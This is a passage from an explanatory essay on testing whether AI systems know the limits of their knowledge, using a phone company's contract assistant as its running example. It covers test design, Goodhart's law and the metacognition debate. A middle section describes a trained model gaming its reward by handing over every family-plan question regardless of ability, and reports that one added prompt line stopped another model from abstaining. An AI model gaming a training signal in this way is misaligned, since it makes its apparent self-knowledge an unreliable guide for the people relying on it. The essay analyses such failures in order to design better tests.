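| Looking something up | It notices when information is missing | It always searches | Supply the information in half of the cases and charge for searches |
| Revising an answer | It weighs evidence | It gives in to pressure | Vary evidence and tone independently |
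| Applying a concept | It can use the rule in cases like those tested | It matches familiar words to familiar answers | Use pairs that differ in one decisive fact |
| Solving altered problems | Its method works beyond the original questions | It remembers the answers, and the changes happen not to matter | Make changes that reverse the answer, and others that should leave it alone |

The phone company should test handing over first, because that is the behaviour it will use. Altered problems are probably the best test of how the system will handle new contracts, because a new contract is in effect an altered old one.

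### When the substitute becomes the target

A behaviour is more informative before anyone trains a system to show it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose a developer rewards the phone company's system for handing over questions it would get wrong, and it gets most of the training questions about family plans wrong. The system can earn a good reward by handing over every question that mentions a family plan, and on a test with similar questions it will look as if it knows its limits. If the company then simplifies its family plans, the system will keep handing those questions over, even if it could now answer them correctly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that a model may likewise become more reliable in practice by giving lower confidence to questions it perceives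 as difficult, without having any self-knowledge.

The trained models in earlier experiments had this problem. Damani and colleagues' model was far better calibrated on the type of question it had trained on than on others, and one added line stopped Moon's model from abstaining. Training was still useful in some of these experiments, and a company that wants a system to hand over its errors should welcome training that teaches it to do so. But good results after training are mainly evidence about questions like those in the training set.

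A company seldom knows what a developer has trained a model to do. Ackerman admits that some models may have learned in training which types of question they are bad at. But models from several developers succeeded at the Delegate Game, and they did as well on obscure facts as on science questions, though they are unlikely to have had such training for obscure facts.

The phone company can protect itself by testing a behaviour it kept out of training. If it trains its system to hand over questions, it can test looking things up or betting instead, using questions on a subject the training left out. Animal researchers have a similar safeguard in tasks that need little training. Monkeys often need long training to use a skip button, so their skill might be a product of that training. The tubes task needs very little, and in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, free-ranging monkeys did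 about as well on it as captive ones.

### Part of understanding, or only a sign of it

People who agree on these results can still disagree about what they mean. Some see understanding as a set of abilities, so they count these behaviours as part of it. On this view, a system that shows these behaviours over a wide range of cases understands contracts to that extent. Its use of surface cues needn't count against it, because people probably rely on external cues too when they judge what they know.

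Others think the behaviours only predict what a system will do. Liu and colleagues describe the argument that language models have no real metacognition, because they only reproduce patterns of careful behaviour from their training text. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* presents a different reason for doubt, from the psychologist Josef Perner, who distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain. A system could hand over a question because it is uncertain, without knowing that it is.

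Ackerman's games weaken the argument from imitation, since a model is unlikely to have read many examples of when to give a question to a fictitious teammate. But they don't refute it, because the models often based their choices on what people in general would find difficult. Perner's distinction is harder to test because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, a system that knows its own states and one that doesn't can give identical reports. The paper recommends experiments in which the two would behave differently, backed by evidence from inside the model, which researchers can observe far more completely than they can a brain.

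The disagreement makes little difference to a forecast about familiar questions, but it affects how much a company should infer about a system's other abilities from success in one area. If the abilities belong together, as they seem to in a person who understands a contract, a system that has several of them probably has the others. If they are separate skills that training happened to produce, each needs its own test. The evidence on language models so far favours separate tests, since the models that did best at delegating were not the ones that did best at avoiding their earlier answers.
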